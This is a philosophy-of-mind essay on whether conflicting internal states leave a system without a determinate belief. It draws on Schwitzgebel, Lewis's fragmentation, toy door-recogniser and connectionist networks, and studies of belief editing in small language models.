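# Do simple learned systems have determinate beliefs when their internal states conflict?

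## What a determinate belief is and how conflict threatens it

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines belief as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Beliefs matter mainly because they help to explain action. For example, Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Usually what a person says, does and feels all point to the same belief. When they conflict, it is hard to tell which of them settles what the person believes. This problem arises for animals, for people who act against what they sincerely say, and for patients with the Capgras delusion, who insist that a relative is an impostor. It also arises for language models whose answers differ from what a probe, a small classifier, reads from their internal activations.

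Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes a driver called Ben, who reads in an email that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month. He realises at once that he will have to take another road. The next morning he takes his old route and remembers the email only when he sees the bridge, and he makes the same mistake the day after. He also allows no extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to pick up the dry cleaning because it has not occurred to him that the new route passes the cleaner's. Yet if someone asked him about the bridge at breakfast, he would sincerely say that it is closed. What does he believe about the bridge as he drives towards it?

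### The terms of the question

The content of a belief is a proposition, something that can be true or false. A *propositional attitude* is a mental state directed at a proposition. Believing that Ann is here, wanting her to be here and imagining that she is here are different attitudes to the same proposition. An *identification response* is any internal or outward reaction that treats a thing as a particular individual or kind, as when someone smiles and steps forward because Ann has come in. A system can respond this way without having beliefs. For example, a turnstile that opens for Ann's pass responds to her as Ann, but hardly anyone would say it believes something about her.

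A belief is *determinate* if there is a fact about whether the system has it and a fact about what its content is. Either fact may be missing. In *attitude indeterminacy*, no fact settles whether the system believes a proposition, imagines it or has no attitude to it. For example, there may be no fact about whether a widower who still sets a place for his wife believes she is coming to dinner. In *content indeterminacy*, the system has a belief-like state, but no fact settles which of several propositions is its content. A toddler who says "dog" when she sees a sheep plainly takes the animal to be something, but perhaps nothing settles whether she takes it to be a dog or just a woolly thing on four legs.

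Both conditions differ from an observer's ignorance, since a poker player may have a determinate belief about his opponent's hand even if nobody at the table can work out what it is. The two indeterminacies may well occur together. Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, argues that when someone's behaviour departs far enough from what a belief would lead one to expect, it becomes doubtful that she grasps exactly that proposition. She may be disposed to assert the sentence, but this does not show that the content is fixed and that the only open question is what to call her attitude.

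Philosophers disagree about what kind of fact makes it true that someone believes something. Their answers determine whether there is no fact about what a system with conflicting states believes, or a fact that is hard to discover.

### Three accounts of believing

According to *representationalism*, to believe something is to have an internal representation with that content playing the role of belief. Jerry Fodor, a main defender of the view, took these representations to be sentences in an internal language of thought (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Schwitzgebel (2022) describes the mechanism in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, though he rejects the view. The mind stores a representation with the content P, retrieves it when P is relevant and reasons with it. A failure to retrieve it is a performance error, and the person still believes P as long as they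 could in principle retrieve the representation in some circumstances. So if Ben has stored the representation that the bridge is closed, he believes it is closed even while he drives towards it. If he has also stored an older representation that the bridge is open, and this one guides his driving, he believes that too, since a mind can store both P and not-P. On the account of Eric Mandelbaum, a contemporary representationalist, someone who hears that dogs are made of paper believes it while also believing that they are not. This is so even after the person rejects the claim as obviously false, because the representation has been stored and has begun to influence their thought.

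Representationalists do not count every representation as a belief. The early visual system, for example, contains many representations that nobody believes. In his discussion of Ben, Schwitzgebel argues that the major versions of the view all require some broader integration with the rest of the mind, and that two conflicting representations might each have only part of it. A representationalist could then say that each one partly fills the role of a belief. Representationalism does not require belief to be all or nothing, although the metaphor of "belief boxes" suggests that it does.

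Schwitzgebel's own view is *dispositionalism*, on which to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel as a believer would. *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (Schwitzgebel 2000) bases this account on the "dispositional stereotype", the cluster of dispositions that people are apt to associate with a given belief. For the belief that there is beer in the fridge, the stereotype includes saying so when asked, going to the fridge when one wants a beer, being surprised to find none there, and concluding that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. To believe that P is to match the stereotype to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects, and what counts as appropriate varies with context.

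The account must set aside failures that do not matter. Joe may know there is beer in his fridge but say nothing because a gunman has told him to keep quiet. Schwitzgebel calls such circumstances excusing conditions. He has no general rule for them, but observes that an excused failure tends to stay within a narrow range of circumstances. Once the gunman leaves, Joe again behaves in every way like someone who knows about the beer. Ben's failure, by contrast, extends to his planning. One wrong turn would look like distraction, but he also misjudges his travelling time and the errand to the cleaner's. A dispositionalist will conclude that Ben only partly matches the stereotype for believing that the bridge is closed. Flatly contradictory belief is impossible on this view, because no one can fully match the stereotypes for believing the bridge closed and believing it open, just as no one can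 have the full profile of both an extravert and an introvert.

*Interpretationism*, which Daniel Dennett defends, is the view that a system has whatever beliefs best predict its behaviour when it is treated as a rational agent. An interpreter works out what the system ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett therefore denies that beliefs are concrete particulars in the head; Bendaña and Mandelbaum (2021), in *The Fragmentation of Belief*, report that he considers them "explanatory abstracta". On this view, conflict among internal states matters only through its effects on the pattern of behaviour. Ascribing to Ben the belief that the bridge is closed predicts what he will say, and ascribing the opposite belief predicts his route, but neither predicts all his behaviour over the week. Schwitzgebel notes that Dennett stresses that such patterns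 can fit an ascription to a greater or lesser degree. If two ascriptions predict equally well, an interpretationist has no further grounds for choosing between them.

The accounts differ over what an investigator would learn by looking inside. For a representationalist, finding the stored representation and tracing its effects could settle the question. For the other two camps, it could at most explain why the person has certain dispositions or a certain pattern of behaviour. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2018), in *Against dispositionalism*, defend a version of representationalism on which beliefs are relations to structured mental representations, and the generalisations about how people acquire, store and change beliefs determine what those relations are. They count it as an advantage that their theory offers causes, while dispositionalism offers only patterns. Schwitzgebel replies that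 we can explain extraversion without positing an inner switch set to "E", although something inside the extravert surely does explain it. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!* (2023), he adds that representationalists have trouble saying which specific representation governs any particular inference or action. His reply works well against the assumption that every belief has its own matching item in the head, but it has less force against someone who has found such an item in a particular system. Whether anyone has found one is an empirical question.

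### Fragmentation

The standard example of a mind that holds conflicting beliefs in an orderly way comes from David Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). Lewis reports that he once thought that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs still conflict, because a street within 20 degrees of east–west and a railway within 20 degrees of north–south must differ in direction by at least 50 degrees.

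In classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence, yet Lewis did not believe everything. He explained this by saying that his beliefs were divided into overlapping fragments, which were active in different situations and never all at once. One fragment contained the street's direction and the claim that the street and railway were parallel. Another contained the railway's direction and that same claim. Each fragment was consistent. Lewis proposed that something is true according to a person's whole system of beliefs if and only if it is true according to at least one fragment of it. By this rule he believed each of the three propositions but not their conjunction, because no single fragment implied it. The rule also makes inferences from several premises unsafe, because a conclusion drawn from two fragments may be true according to neither.

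Philosophers call this view *fragmentation*. One mind can hold several separate bodies of belief, each guiding it in different circumstances. The view allows outright contradiction as well as inconsistency spread over three propositions. If the street runs within 20 degrees of east–west and the railway within 20 degrees of the street, then the railway runs within 40 degrees of east–west, so it does not run roughly north–south. One of Lewis's fragments therefore implied that the railway did not run roughly north–south, while the other contained the proposition that it did, and by his rule he believed both.

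He also accepts a stricter rule as legitimate and intuitive, on which something is true according to the whole system only if it is true according to every fragment. Under this rule, he believed that the street and the railway were roughly parallel but did not believe that the street ran east–west, although he would have said it did if asked. The fragments are the same under either rule, so we cannot tell how many beliefs a mind has about the railway just from learning that it has fragments. We also need a reason to prefer one rule, and that reason has to come from an account of what believing is.

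Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, recommends fragmentation as a research programme for all cases in which people can use information to guide some behaviour but not other behaviour. Ben fits this description well, because he can use the information that the bridge is closed when he answers questions but, most mornings, not when he steers. Bendaña and Mandelbaum turn the idea into a claim about cognitive architecture. They hold that the mind keeps information in separate data structures, or fragments, which it can access independently, that it normally revises one fragment at a time, and that it may keep copies of the same belief in several. They reject the picture of a single web of belief, in which all of a person's beliefs sit in one database, guide reasoning together and adjust to remain consistent whenever one of them changes. A clash between P and not-P triggers revision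 when both are in the same fragment, but it need not when they are in different fragments, so the conflict can last for years.

Some of their evidence comes from conditioning. A dog that has learned in one room to expect food when a bell rings will stop salivating if the bell rings repeatedly without food in a second room. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again without new training. Researchers have found this effect, called renewal, even after 160 trials of unlearning. A separate store of information that is inactive in the second room, and so is not revised there, would explain it. But an animal that has learned that the bell means food in one room and not in the other has consistent beliefs. Renewal therefore supports the claim that context governs which information the mind uses, but gives much weaker support to the claim that the mind contains inconsistent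 beliefs. Better evidence for the second claim would come from cases more like Lewis's, where the contents cannot all be true together.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow readers who reserve the word "belief" for reflectively endorsed states to substitute "information" throughout, which leaves open whether the contents of a fragment are beliefs at all. They also see no important difference between having two databases, only one of them accessible at a time, and having a single database with access to only half of it. The term "fragment" also risks merely redescribing the behaviour. Saying that Ben's steering fragment lacks the news about the bridge explains little if the only evidence for the fragment is that he steers as though he had not heard. The explanation is more informative when it also predicts something else, such as which other items of news will fail to affect his driving.

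### In-between belief and middling confidence

Fragmentation divides the mind into parts that can each believe something outright, whereas Schwitzgebel keeps the mind whole and gives up the outright belief. His *In-Between Believing* (2001) introduced the phrase "in-between state of belief" for the condition of a person when it would be a little inaccurate to say that he believes P, and also a little inaccurate to say that he does not. Such a person fits the profile of a believer only in part. The term *in-between belief* labels this partial fit, not a further attitude alongside believing and doubting.

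Rowbottom (2007), in *'In-Between Believing' and Degrees of Belief*, finds none of Schwitzgebel's three examples convincing. In one, Schwitzgebel knows the surname of Konstantin, a student across the hall, and gradually forgets it over sixty years. For a long period in between, he can recall it in some contexts but not in others. Rowbottom replies that a man who is blind drunk cannot recall his neighbour's name either, so by this standard all belief would be in-between. (The excusing conditions seem to help Schwitzgebel here, because they cover a temporary shutdown of the mind but not decades of fading.) In another example, a teacher, Roshini, always lists the low prime numbers correctly but readily gives a definition of "prime" that includes the number 1. Rowbottom considers this a plain case of inconsistent beliefs. In the remaining example, Antonio feels sure in some settings that God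 exists and just as sure in others that He does not. Rowbottom objects that strength of feeling is a poor guide to strength of belief, since people feel almost nothing about what they take for granted.

He proposes that degrees of belief can account for such cases. A degree of belief is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident someone is in a proposition, but a middling number is not what Schwitzgebel has in mind. Suppose a colleague of Ben's has heard a rumour about the bridge and gives it an even chance of being closed. She leaves early, checks the traffic news and keeps the other road in mind. Her state is determinate because there is a fact about which proposition she is unsure of and how unsure she is. Ben does none of these things. At breakfast he would bet heavily that the bridge is closed, yet half an hour later he is driving to it without hesitation. Averaging the two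 into a confidence of one half would wrongly predict that he hedges as his colleague does.

Rowbottom writes D(p, B) for someone's degree of belief in p given background information B, instead of averaging degrees of belief. He points out that a person can consistently have D(p, B) = 0 and D(p, B₁) = 1, so a change of context that changes the background information can move confidence from one extreme to the other. Where mood makes the difference instead of information, he suggests describing in-between believing as a degree of belief that is highly sensitive to context. The formula is hard to apply to Ben, who read the email and still has the information in it, as the slap on the forehead shows. If B changes between the kitchen and the car, it has to stand for the information he is using, not the information he has. Fragmentation then explains the change in his confidence, and the degrees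 of belief only describe it.

Schwitzgebel raises two further objections to this shifting view, using the example of Juliet, a professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but whose unguarded reactions to her students are consistently biased. The first is that people keep their beliefs when they aren't using them, and the shifting view doesn't specify what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn. The second is that she can undervalue a black student's essay on intellectual equality while agreeing with its conclusion, so both responses occur at once. This objection seems more damaging, because a single number cannot be high and low at the same time.

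Rowbottom's warning about mixed evidence is more convincing. Someone who skates warily on thin ice and warns nobody may be a prankster who is certain that the ice is thin and hopes to see others fall through. He has an ordinary determinate belief despite his mixed behaviour. Schwitzgebel agrees about such cases and treats the malice as an excusing condition. Calling a belief in-between is therefore justified only after a search finds no motive, obstacle or misunderstanding that explains the behaviour. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, reject the larger claim that in-between cases favour dispositionalism over representationalism. Schwitzgebel himself gives them some support, since he allows that a representation can partly fill its role and so produce in-between cases too.

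### Three possible verdicts

If one part of a system responds "this is Ann" and another responds "this is not Ann", one possible view is that only one of these states is a belief. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that the belief is the considered judgment. For Gendler, belief responds to evidence, whereas Ben's pull towards the old route is an "alief", her word for an automatic, habitual response. David Hunter instead identifies belief by conduct, and holds that people can believe things they themselves judge to be false. The shifting view is similar in that it allows only one belief at a time. Anyone who takes this approach needs a reason for choosing one state over the other, and Gendler's reason is open to challenge. Habits also respond to evidence, since a person who starts parking in a new lot soon sets off in the right direction without thinking about it, and liberal or religious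 judgments may hardly change whatever the evidence.

Another view is that there are two beliefs. Brie Gertler appears to favour this view for cases like Ben's, and it follows from Mandelbaum's account of storage and from Lewis's more permissive rule. Schwitzgebel objects that it adds only confusion to a description of how the person acts in different respects. But if each state enters into its own inferences, guides several kinds of action and changes under different evidence, attributing two beliefs lets us predict which pieces of information the system will combine and which it will keep apart. If one of the states produces only a single twitch or word, the case for calling it a second belief is weak.

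The remaining verdict is that there is no determinate belief. Tumulty answers the objection that the person must then be in some other definite state by pointing out that someone who cannot quite carry the tune of "Tea for Two" need not be singing some other song. We can also accept this verdict and still talk about beliefs in the ordinary way. Schwitzgebel has a computer that is stable except just after a print job, and he will call it stable to a son who wants to play games on an aeroplane and unstable to a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Similarly, it can be convenient to say that Ben believes the bridge is closed, provided the listener is not counting on him for a lift.

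## Small networks in which no single state is the verdict

We struggle to say what Ben believes partly because nobody can look inside his head and see what became of the news about the bridge. Some machines are simple enough that we can know every part and connection. If people still disagree about what such a machine believes, the reason can't be that they lack information about how it works.

### A door with two recognisers

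Suppose an office door has a camera and a microphone. A face recogniser uses the camera image to estimate the probability that the visitor is Ann, and a voice recogniser estimates the same probability from how the visitor says "good morning". Both start from even odds. If the face recogniser's estimate is above 0.5, a loudspeaker greets Ann by name. If the voice recogniser's estimate is above 0.5, the lock opens. Nothing connects the two halves of the system. If the face recogniser gives 0.9 and the voice recogniser gives 0.2, the loudspeaker greets Ann and the door stays locked.

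A representationalist will find two candidates for the belief, each controlling one action. The system has two contradictory beliefs if controlling one action is enough, and none if a belief must be available to the rest of the system. A dispositionalist will say that the system only partly matches the stereotype for believing that Ann is here, because it greets her but does not let her in. Even if it opened the door, it would match poorly, since it cannot feel surprise or draw conclusions. The fragmentation view fits the wiring almost perfectly. Under Lewis's permissive rule, the system believes both that the visitor is Ann and that the visitor is not Ann. Under his stricter rule, it believes neither.

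An interpretationist could also adjust the desires. Perhaps the system believes that the visitor is Ann, and wants to greet her but keep her out. This predicts everything that happened that morning. But if Ann comes back the next day without a cold, and the voice recogniser gives 0.8, the lock opens, which a system that wanted to keep her out would not allow. With the desires fixed, the belief that the visitor is Ann wrongly predicts that the lock would open on the first morning, and the belief that she is not Ann wrongly predicts that the system would not greet her.

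Now add a unit that combines the two estimates. The odds on a proposition are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so 0.9 gives odds of 9 and 0.2 gives odds of 0.25. Because both recognisers started from even odds, these numbers also measure the strength of the evidence. The face is nine times as probable if the visitor is Ann as it is if she is someone else, and the voice is only a quarter as probable. If the two cues are independent once we fix who the visitor is, the unit can multiply them:

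9 × 0.25 = 2.25, and 2.25 / (1 + 2.25) ≈ 0.69.

This number now controls both the loudspeaker and the lock, so the system greets the visitor and lets her in. Different starting odds can change the system's answer, but it still has only one. If only one visitor in ten is Ann, the starting odds are 1/9, the same evidence gives odds of 0.25, and the probability falls to 0.2, so the system neither greets the visitor nor lets her in.

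The three accounts differ much less here. A representationalist can point to one state that guides everything the system does. The recognisers still conflict, but their estimates now serve as evidence, like the representations in early vision that nobody believes. A dispositionalist finds that the two dispositions agree, and an interpretationist can predict both actions from a single ascription. All three theorists might prefer to call 0.69 a fairly confident opinion instead of a belief, but the opinion has one strength and is about one proposition.

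We cannot always tell the two versions apart by watching them. Suppose the owner worries about burglars and sets the lock to open only above 0.95. The combining unit gives 0.69, so the loudspeaker greets Ann and the door stays locked, exactly as in the first version. But here the mixed behaviour comes from one degree of confidence and two thresholds, as when you wave to someone who is probably your friend but would not hand her your car keys. We can find out which version we have by changing one input. If the face recogniser gives 0.99 and the voice recogniser still gives 0.2, the combined odds are 99 × 0.25 = 24.75, the probability is about 0.96, and the lock opens, whereas in the first version it would stay locked however clear the face was.

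### From conflict to indeterminacy

The first version of the door suggests a general argument that conflicting responses leave a system without a determinate belief:

1. Some of the system's identification responses treat the visitor as Ann, and others treat her as someone else.
2. When a system's identification responses conflict in this way, nothing settles one answer for the system as a whole. (The Capgras case will challenge this premise.)
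3. A system has a determinate belief about whether the visitor is Ann only if something settles one answer for the system as a whole.
4. Therefore, the system has no determinate belief about whether the visitor is Ann.

Anyone who thinks a mind can hold two beliefs in separate fragments will reject premise 3, because each fragment may have a definite answer of its own. Premise 2 is more vulnerable. The combining unit is a counterexample, because it resolves the conflict between the two recognisers. A defender of the argument could reply that the door has no beliefs, so it cannot show how conflict affects things that do. But the defender cannot say this of a human patient who has conflicting responses to his wife's face and firmly maintains that she is an impostor.

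Premise 2 would be hard to deny if we weakened it to cover only conflicts that nothing in the system resolves. But observing a conflict would then not be enough to apply the argument. We would also have to show that no other part of the system settles the answer, and that parts which seem separate do not influence each other.

### Whether a thermostat believes anything

The defender's reply assumes that simple devices have no beliefs, but John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research, claims in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) that even a thermostat can have them. He allows it three: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is all right. For McCarthy, ascribing a belief to a machine is *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine that it would express about a person, and *useful* when it helps us understand, predict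 or repair the machine. He thinks such ascriptions are most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, such as thermostats, and most useful for things whose structure we hardly know.

McCarthy also proposes a way to decide what a machine believes. A belief function, B(s, p), specifies for each state s and each sentence p whether the machine believes p in that state. A good function assigns no more beliefs than it needs to, and those beliefs are as consistent as possible, change sensibly as information arrives, and represent the machine's behaviour as serving its goals. Several functions may be reasonably good, and McCarthy's rule is that the machine believes p in state s if it does so according to all of them.

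This rule gives a precise sense in which the first door might lack a determinate belief. One function ascribes the belief that the visitor is Ann and treats the lock as a fault. Another ascribes the opposite belief and treats the greeting as a fault. If both functions are reasonably good, the system believes neither proposition by McCarthy's rule, because neither belief is ascribed by both. McCarthy compares the search for a belief function to solving a cryptogram. Codebreakers seldom prove that their solution is the only one, but they almost never find two unless the message is very short. The door is like a very short message because it has so few inputs and actions. A system with many more would provide many more ways to rule out rival interpretations.

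The usual objection is that such ascriptions add nothing to a mechanical explanation. The heating came on because a metal strip bent and closed a circuit, and we don't need to add that the thermostat believed the room was too cold. Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a way to make this objection precise. Bennett considers an animal that seeks food in many ways in response to many sensory inputs. No single chemical explanation covers just those episodes, but the claim that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it covers them all. His unity condition requires an ascription to unify behaviour that no single mechanical explanation does. The thermostat seems to fail it, because one mechanical explanation covers everything it does. The first door fails too, since each of its two actions has its own short explanation. The door with the combining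 unit does slightly better. If it also recognised Ann's walk and her key card, and turned on her lights and notified her colleagues that she was in, "it takes her for Ann" would summarise a great deal of its behaviour.

McCarthy could accept most of this. He already says that ascriptions to thermostats are more straightforward than useful, and a description can be true even if nobody needs it. The disagreement is about whether a belief ascription must help explain something to be true. If it must, whether a system has beliefs may seem to depend on who is doing the explaining. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict all human behaviour from physics, and asks whether humans would then have no beliefs from the Martians' point of view. According to Lancaster University's course notes on *The intentional stance*, he answers that the Martians would still miss objective patterns that we can describe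 only by treating people as having beliefs. This supports ascribing beliefs to humans, but it gives less support for ascribing them to thermostats, whose pattern is so slight that a physical description leaves out hardly anything.

### Networks with and without a central unit

*Neural Categories* (2008), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, compares two network designs that help to test whether a system needs one central state, such as the combining unit, in order to have one answer. In its example, a factory sorts two kinds of object. A typical "blegg" is blue, egg-shaped and furred, glows in the dark and contains the metal vanadium. A typical "rube" is red, cube-shaped and smooth, does not glow and contains palladium. The network's task is to predict an object's unobserved features from its observed ones.

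Network 1 has a unit for each of the five features and a connection between every pair. Training strengthens the connection between two units when their features often occur together. Suppose an object is furred, egg-shaped and reddish-purple. Activation passes back and forth among the units until the network settles into a stable state with high values for glowing and vanadium. The network therefore predicts these blegg-like features, although no unit stands for "blegg". Network 2 has the same five units, but each connects only to a sixth, central unit. Activation flows from the observed features to the central unit and then to the unobserved features. Network 2 is faster and needs five connections instead of ten. With a hundred features, it would need 100 instead of 4,950.

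We can rebuild the door like Network 1 by removing the combining unit and having each recogniser send its estimate to the other. The face recogniser multiplies its odds of 9 by 0.25, the voice recogniser multiplies its odds of 0.25 by 9, and both arrive at 2.25. The loudspeaker greets Ann and the lock opens, although no single state is the system's verdict. This version behaves just like the one with the combining unit, so premise 2 can fail even in a system without a centre. The first door had no single answer because its two halves were not connected.

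Yudkowsky points out that this design can count the same evidence twice as messages travel back and forth. If the recognisers exchange their new odds and treat them as fresh evidence, both move to 2.25 × 2.25 ≈ 5.06, a probability of about 0.84. After another exchange they reach about 0.96, which would open even the cautious owner's lock. The system has become nearly certain without any new evidence, so agreement among its parts gives it a definite answer but does not make that answer reasonable.

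In a companion essay, *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), Yudkowsky uses the two designs to explain why people argue about categories. About 2 per cent of the blue eggs contain palladium. Whether to call one of these a blegg depends on what we want to know, because it belongs in the rube bin but will glow in the dark like a blegg. Once we have observed every feature of the object, every unit in Network 1 has its value and no question is left, but the central unit in Network 2 can still vary. Yudkowsky suggests that this is why people, whose brains are roughly like Network 2, go on wondering whether the object is *really* a blegg. Similarly, people who know Pluto's orbit, shape and mass still argue about whether it is a planet.

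His claim is about the category of an object and does not easily apply to Ann. A commenter on *Neural Categories* observes that features usually go together for a reason, such as a common process behind them, and that the central unit may represent a real question about which process was at work. A face and a voice go together because they belong to one person. There is still a fact about whether the visitor is Ann, even after we have recorded everything about her face and voice.

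Yudkowsky's idea is more promising when applied to the word "belief". Someone who knows every activation and connection in the first door may still ask whether it *really* believes that Ann is there, and perhaps that question is like the one about Pluto. The connections matter here because we can't work out from the activations at one moment alone what the system would do with a different face or voice, which is what a dispositionalist wants to know. Once we know both, the remaining dispute is about which of the known facts should be called "belief". This may still be worth arguing about if the word is supposed to pick out something that causes behaviour.

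### Sixteen propositions in one network

*Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990) targets the idea that beliefs are separate causes. Connectionism is the approach of modelling cognition with networks of simple units, and eliminativism about belief is the claim that there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston. In *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, the philosopher Frances Egan describes the paper's argument as the most widely debated route from connectionism to eliminativism.

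Ramsey and colleagues built a network with sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. They gave each proposition a sixteen-digit code, eight digits for the animal and eight for the feature. "Dogs", for example, was 11000011 and "have fur" was 00001111. They then trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills". They used back propagation, which adjusts the connection weights and unit biases a little at a time to reduce output errors, and stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The network also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales". The code for cats is no more similar to the code for dogs than to the code for fish, so the network did not get these right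 just because "cats" and "dogs" had similar codes.

The argument depends on what Ramsey and colleagues call *propositional modularity*. They claim that people ordinarily treat beliefs as functionally discrete states that have contents and help cause other mental states and behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a belief can appear, disappear or have an effect without the others doing so. In one of their examples, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another, Inspector Clouseau suspects a butler who claims to have spent the night at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. People ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether he used what he knew about the hotel, what he knew about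 the train, or both.

In a traditional model of memory, each proposition has its own node or sentence, and we can check whether that node or sentence was active when the system drew a conclusion. But in the network that Ramsey and colleagues built, every answer involves many weights, biases and hidden units, each of which helps to store information about many propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the representation of one proposition caused an answer.

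They then trained a second network on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". It differed from the first in many places, and no identifiable part of it held the additional fact. But networks that learn the same thing from different starting weights can also end up very different, which weakens the comparison. To isolate the effect of the seventeenth proposition, we would need to compare these differences with those between two networks trained on the original sixteen. Ramsey and colleagues can still use such variety to argue against the common-sense assumption that "believes that dogs have fur" picks out a natural kind in psychology. If countless networks store the fact that dogs have fur and their weights have nothing in common, the phrase does not pick out a natural kind in connectionist terms.

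They conclude that if human memory works like this, and the network describes the psychology itself rather than just the hardware that carries it out, then there are no beliefs. They do not argue that human memory does work like this.

The first door has two discrete states with clear contents and separate effects, but it gives no single answer. The network gives one clear answer to each question without a discrete state underlying it. Having discrete states therefore does not guarantee a determinate belief about Ann, and someone who rejects propositional modularity can hold that such a belief does not require them.

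### Keeping the network and the beliefs

Ramsey and colleagues consider whether the network might store its propositions separately in a way nobody has noticed. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, but someone who knows the system well enough can still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. The researchers admit that a hidden code of this kind would seriously undermine their argument, and reply that their critics must give some reason to expect one. This was a fair reply in 1990, but it makes the argument depend on what people can find inside a network, and failing to see separate beliefs on inspection does not prove that there are none.

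A more specific proposal identifies the belief that dogs have fur with the pattern in the four hidden units when the network receives that proposition. Ramsey and colleagues object that such patterns last only as long as the input, whereas most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, even when they weren't thinking about it. The belief could instead be the network's disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues accept that this disposition endures, but object that it is inseparable from all the network's other dispositions, so we still cannot say that one belief was causally active while another was not. This objection will not trouble a dispositionalist, who does not take beliefs to be separate causes.

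Andy Clark, a philosopher of cognitive science, tries to preserve the claim that particular beliefs cause actions without requiring each belief to be a separate part of the network. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, reports his proposal that a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. When someone sees a car crash and dials 999, her belief that there has been a crash passes this test, but her belief that cats have fur does not. Stich replies with a case in which Inspector Clouseau actually reasons from his belief about the train. If he had not known about the train, he might have remembered the hotel and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause.

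This is a good objection to the test as Stich states it, but the test has the same problem wherever there are backup causes. If two people throw stones at a window and the first stone breaks it, the window would still have broken without that stone. We do not conclude that there is no fact about which stone broke it. We can follow each stone's path, though, and Ramsey and colleagues deny that there is anything to follow in a network. Clark's proposal therefore works for the crash and the cats but does not resolve Clouseau's case.

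Dennett's interpretationism avoids the problem by rejecting what Ramsey and colleagues say about common sense. Dennett's *True Believers* contrasts two views of belief. On one, asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether he has a particular virus. On the other, it is like asking whether he has style or talent. Failing to find a separate style in a stylish man's brain could not show that he has no style. Stich acknowledges that if belief is like this, nothing about the mechanism could show that people lack beliefs as long as they behave in the right way. But on this view, the question about Clouseau may have no answer when both beliefs would predict the same conclusion. Dennett also doubted that such small networks could scale up to the enormous number of things people know. Ramsey and colleagues answer that if he is right, their conditional claim still stands, because human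 memory then does not work like their network.

Another way out relies on a comparison by Paul Smolensky, a connectionist whose account of such networks Ramsey and colleagues quote at length. He thinks connectionist models stand to older models of the mind roughly as quantum mechanics stands to classical mechanics. Quantum mechanics is deeper and more accurate, but few people think it showed that planets don't exist. If the comparison holds, beliefs could survive as approximate descriptions of what a network does. Ramsey and colleagues concede that the change in physics may well have kept the old objects, but they argue that beliefs are better compared to caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought heat was.

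To choose between these comparisons, we need to know whether "belief" could refer to anything in the networks. One candidate is the set of weight and bias settings that give an output above 0.9 for a given proposition. These settings form a definite region in the space of all possible settings, and every network that accepts the proposition lies in that region. This answers the objection that such networks have nothing in common, but it does not show which belief produced an answer. The region might also be only a mathematical description of the disposition that Ramsey and colleagues have already rejected.

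Stich himself soon doubted the last step of the argument, which goes from the claim that common sense is wrong about many features of beliefs to the conclusion that there are none. If "belief" refers only to something that fits nearly everything common sense says about beliefs, then even modest errors would mean that there are no beliefs, and the same standard would rule out most of the entities in current science. If it refers to whatever inner state people were trying to describe, however poorly, then it is hard to see why phlogiston does not exist too, as a badly misunderstood form of oxygen. Stich came to think that no correct theory of reference decides such cases, so "there are no beliefs" is probably neither true nor false. This indeterminacy is in the word "belief" itself, and it could remain even if we understood a system completely and its responses never conflicted.

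### Changing one fact alone

Clark's test is to consider what a system would do without one of its beliefs. We can apply it to a network by trying to change one answer and seeing what else changes. We ordinarily expect a change in one belief to change some others. Someone who learns that a viper is a vertebrate should also conclude that it has a brain, but should not change her mind about whether it is venomous.

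Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, tested this on language models with about 100 million parameters, which are tiny by 2026 standards. On one set of questions, a model gave the same answer to two wordings of a question about 70 per cent of the time, and on another set only 26 per cent. When a model correctly accepted a fact such as "vipers are vertebrates", it was right about the consequence 86 per cent of the time. But when it rejected the consequence, it rejected the original fact only 17 per cent of the time, although logic requires it to do so every time. Hase and colleagues conclude that the models had the qualities of believers only to a limited extent.

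Hase and colleagues then changed the models' weights to correct single mistakes. On true-or-false claims, ordinary training methods corrected the mistake every time and left between 95 and 99 per cent of the other answers unchanged. The side effects were much worse when the model had to complete facts about people, such as which award someone had received. Ordinary training corrected 98 per cent of these mistakes, but answers to unrelated questions about the same person, such as where she had studied, stayed the same only 41 per cent of the time. A method they designed to limit these side effects raised this to 48 per cent but corrected fewer mistakes. After ten corrections in a row, both methods preserved only about 7 per cent of the unrelated answers.

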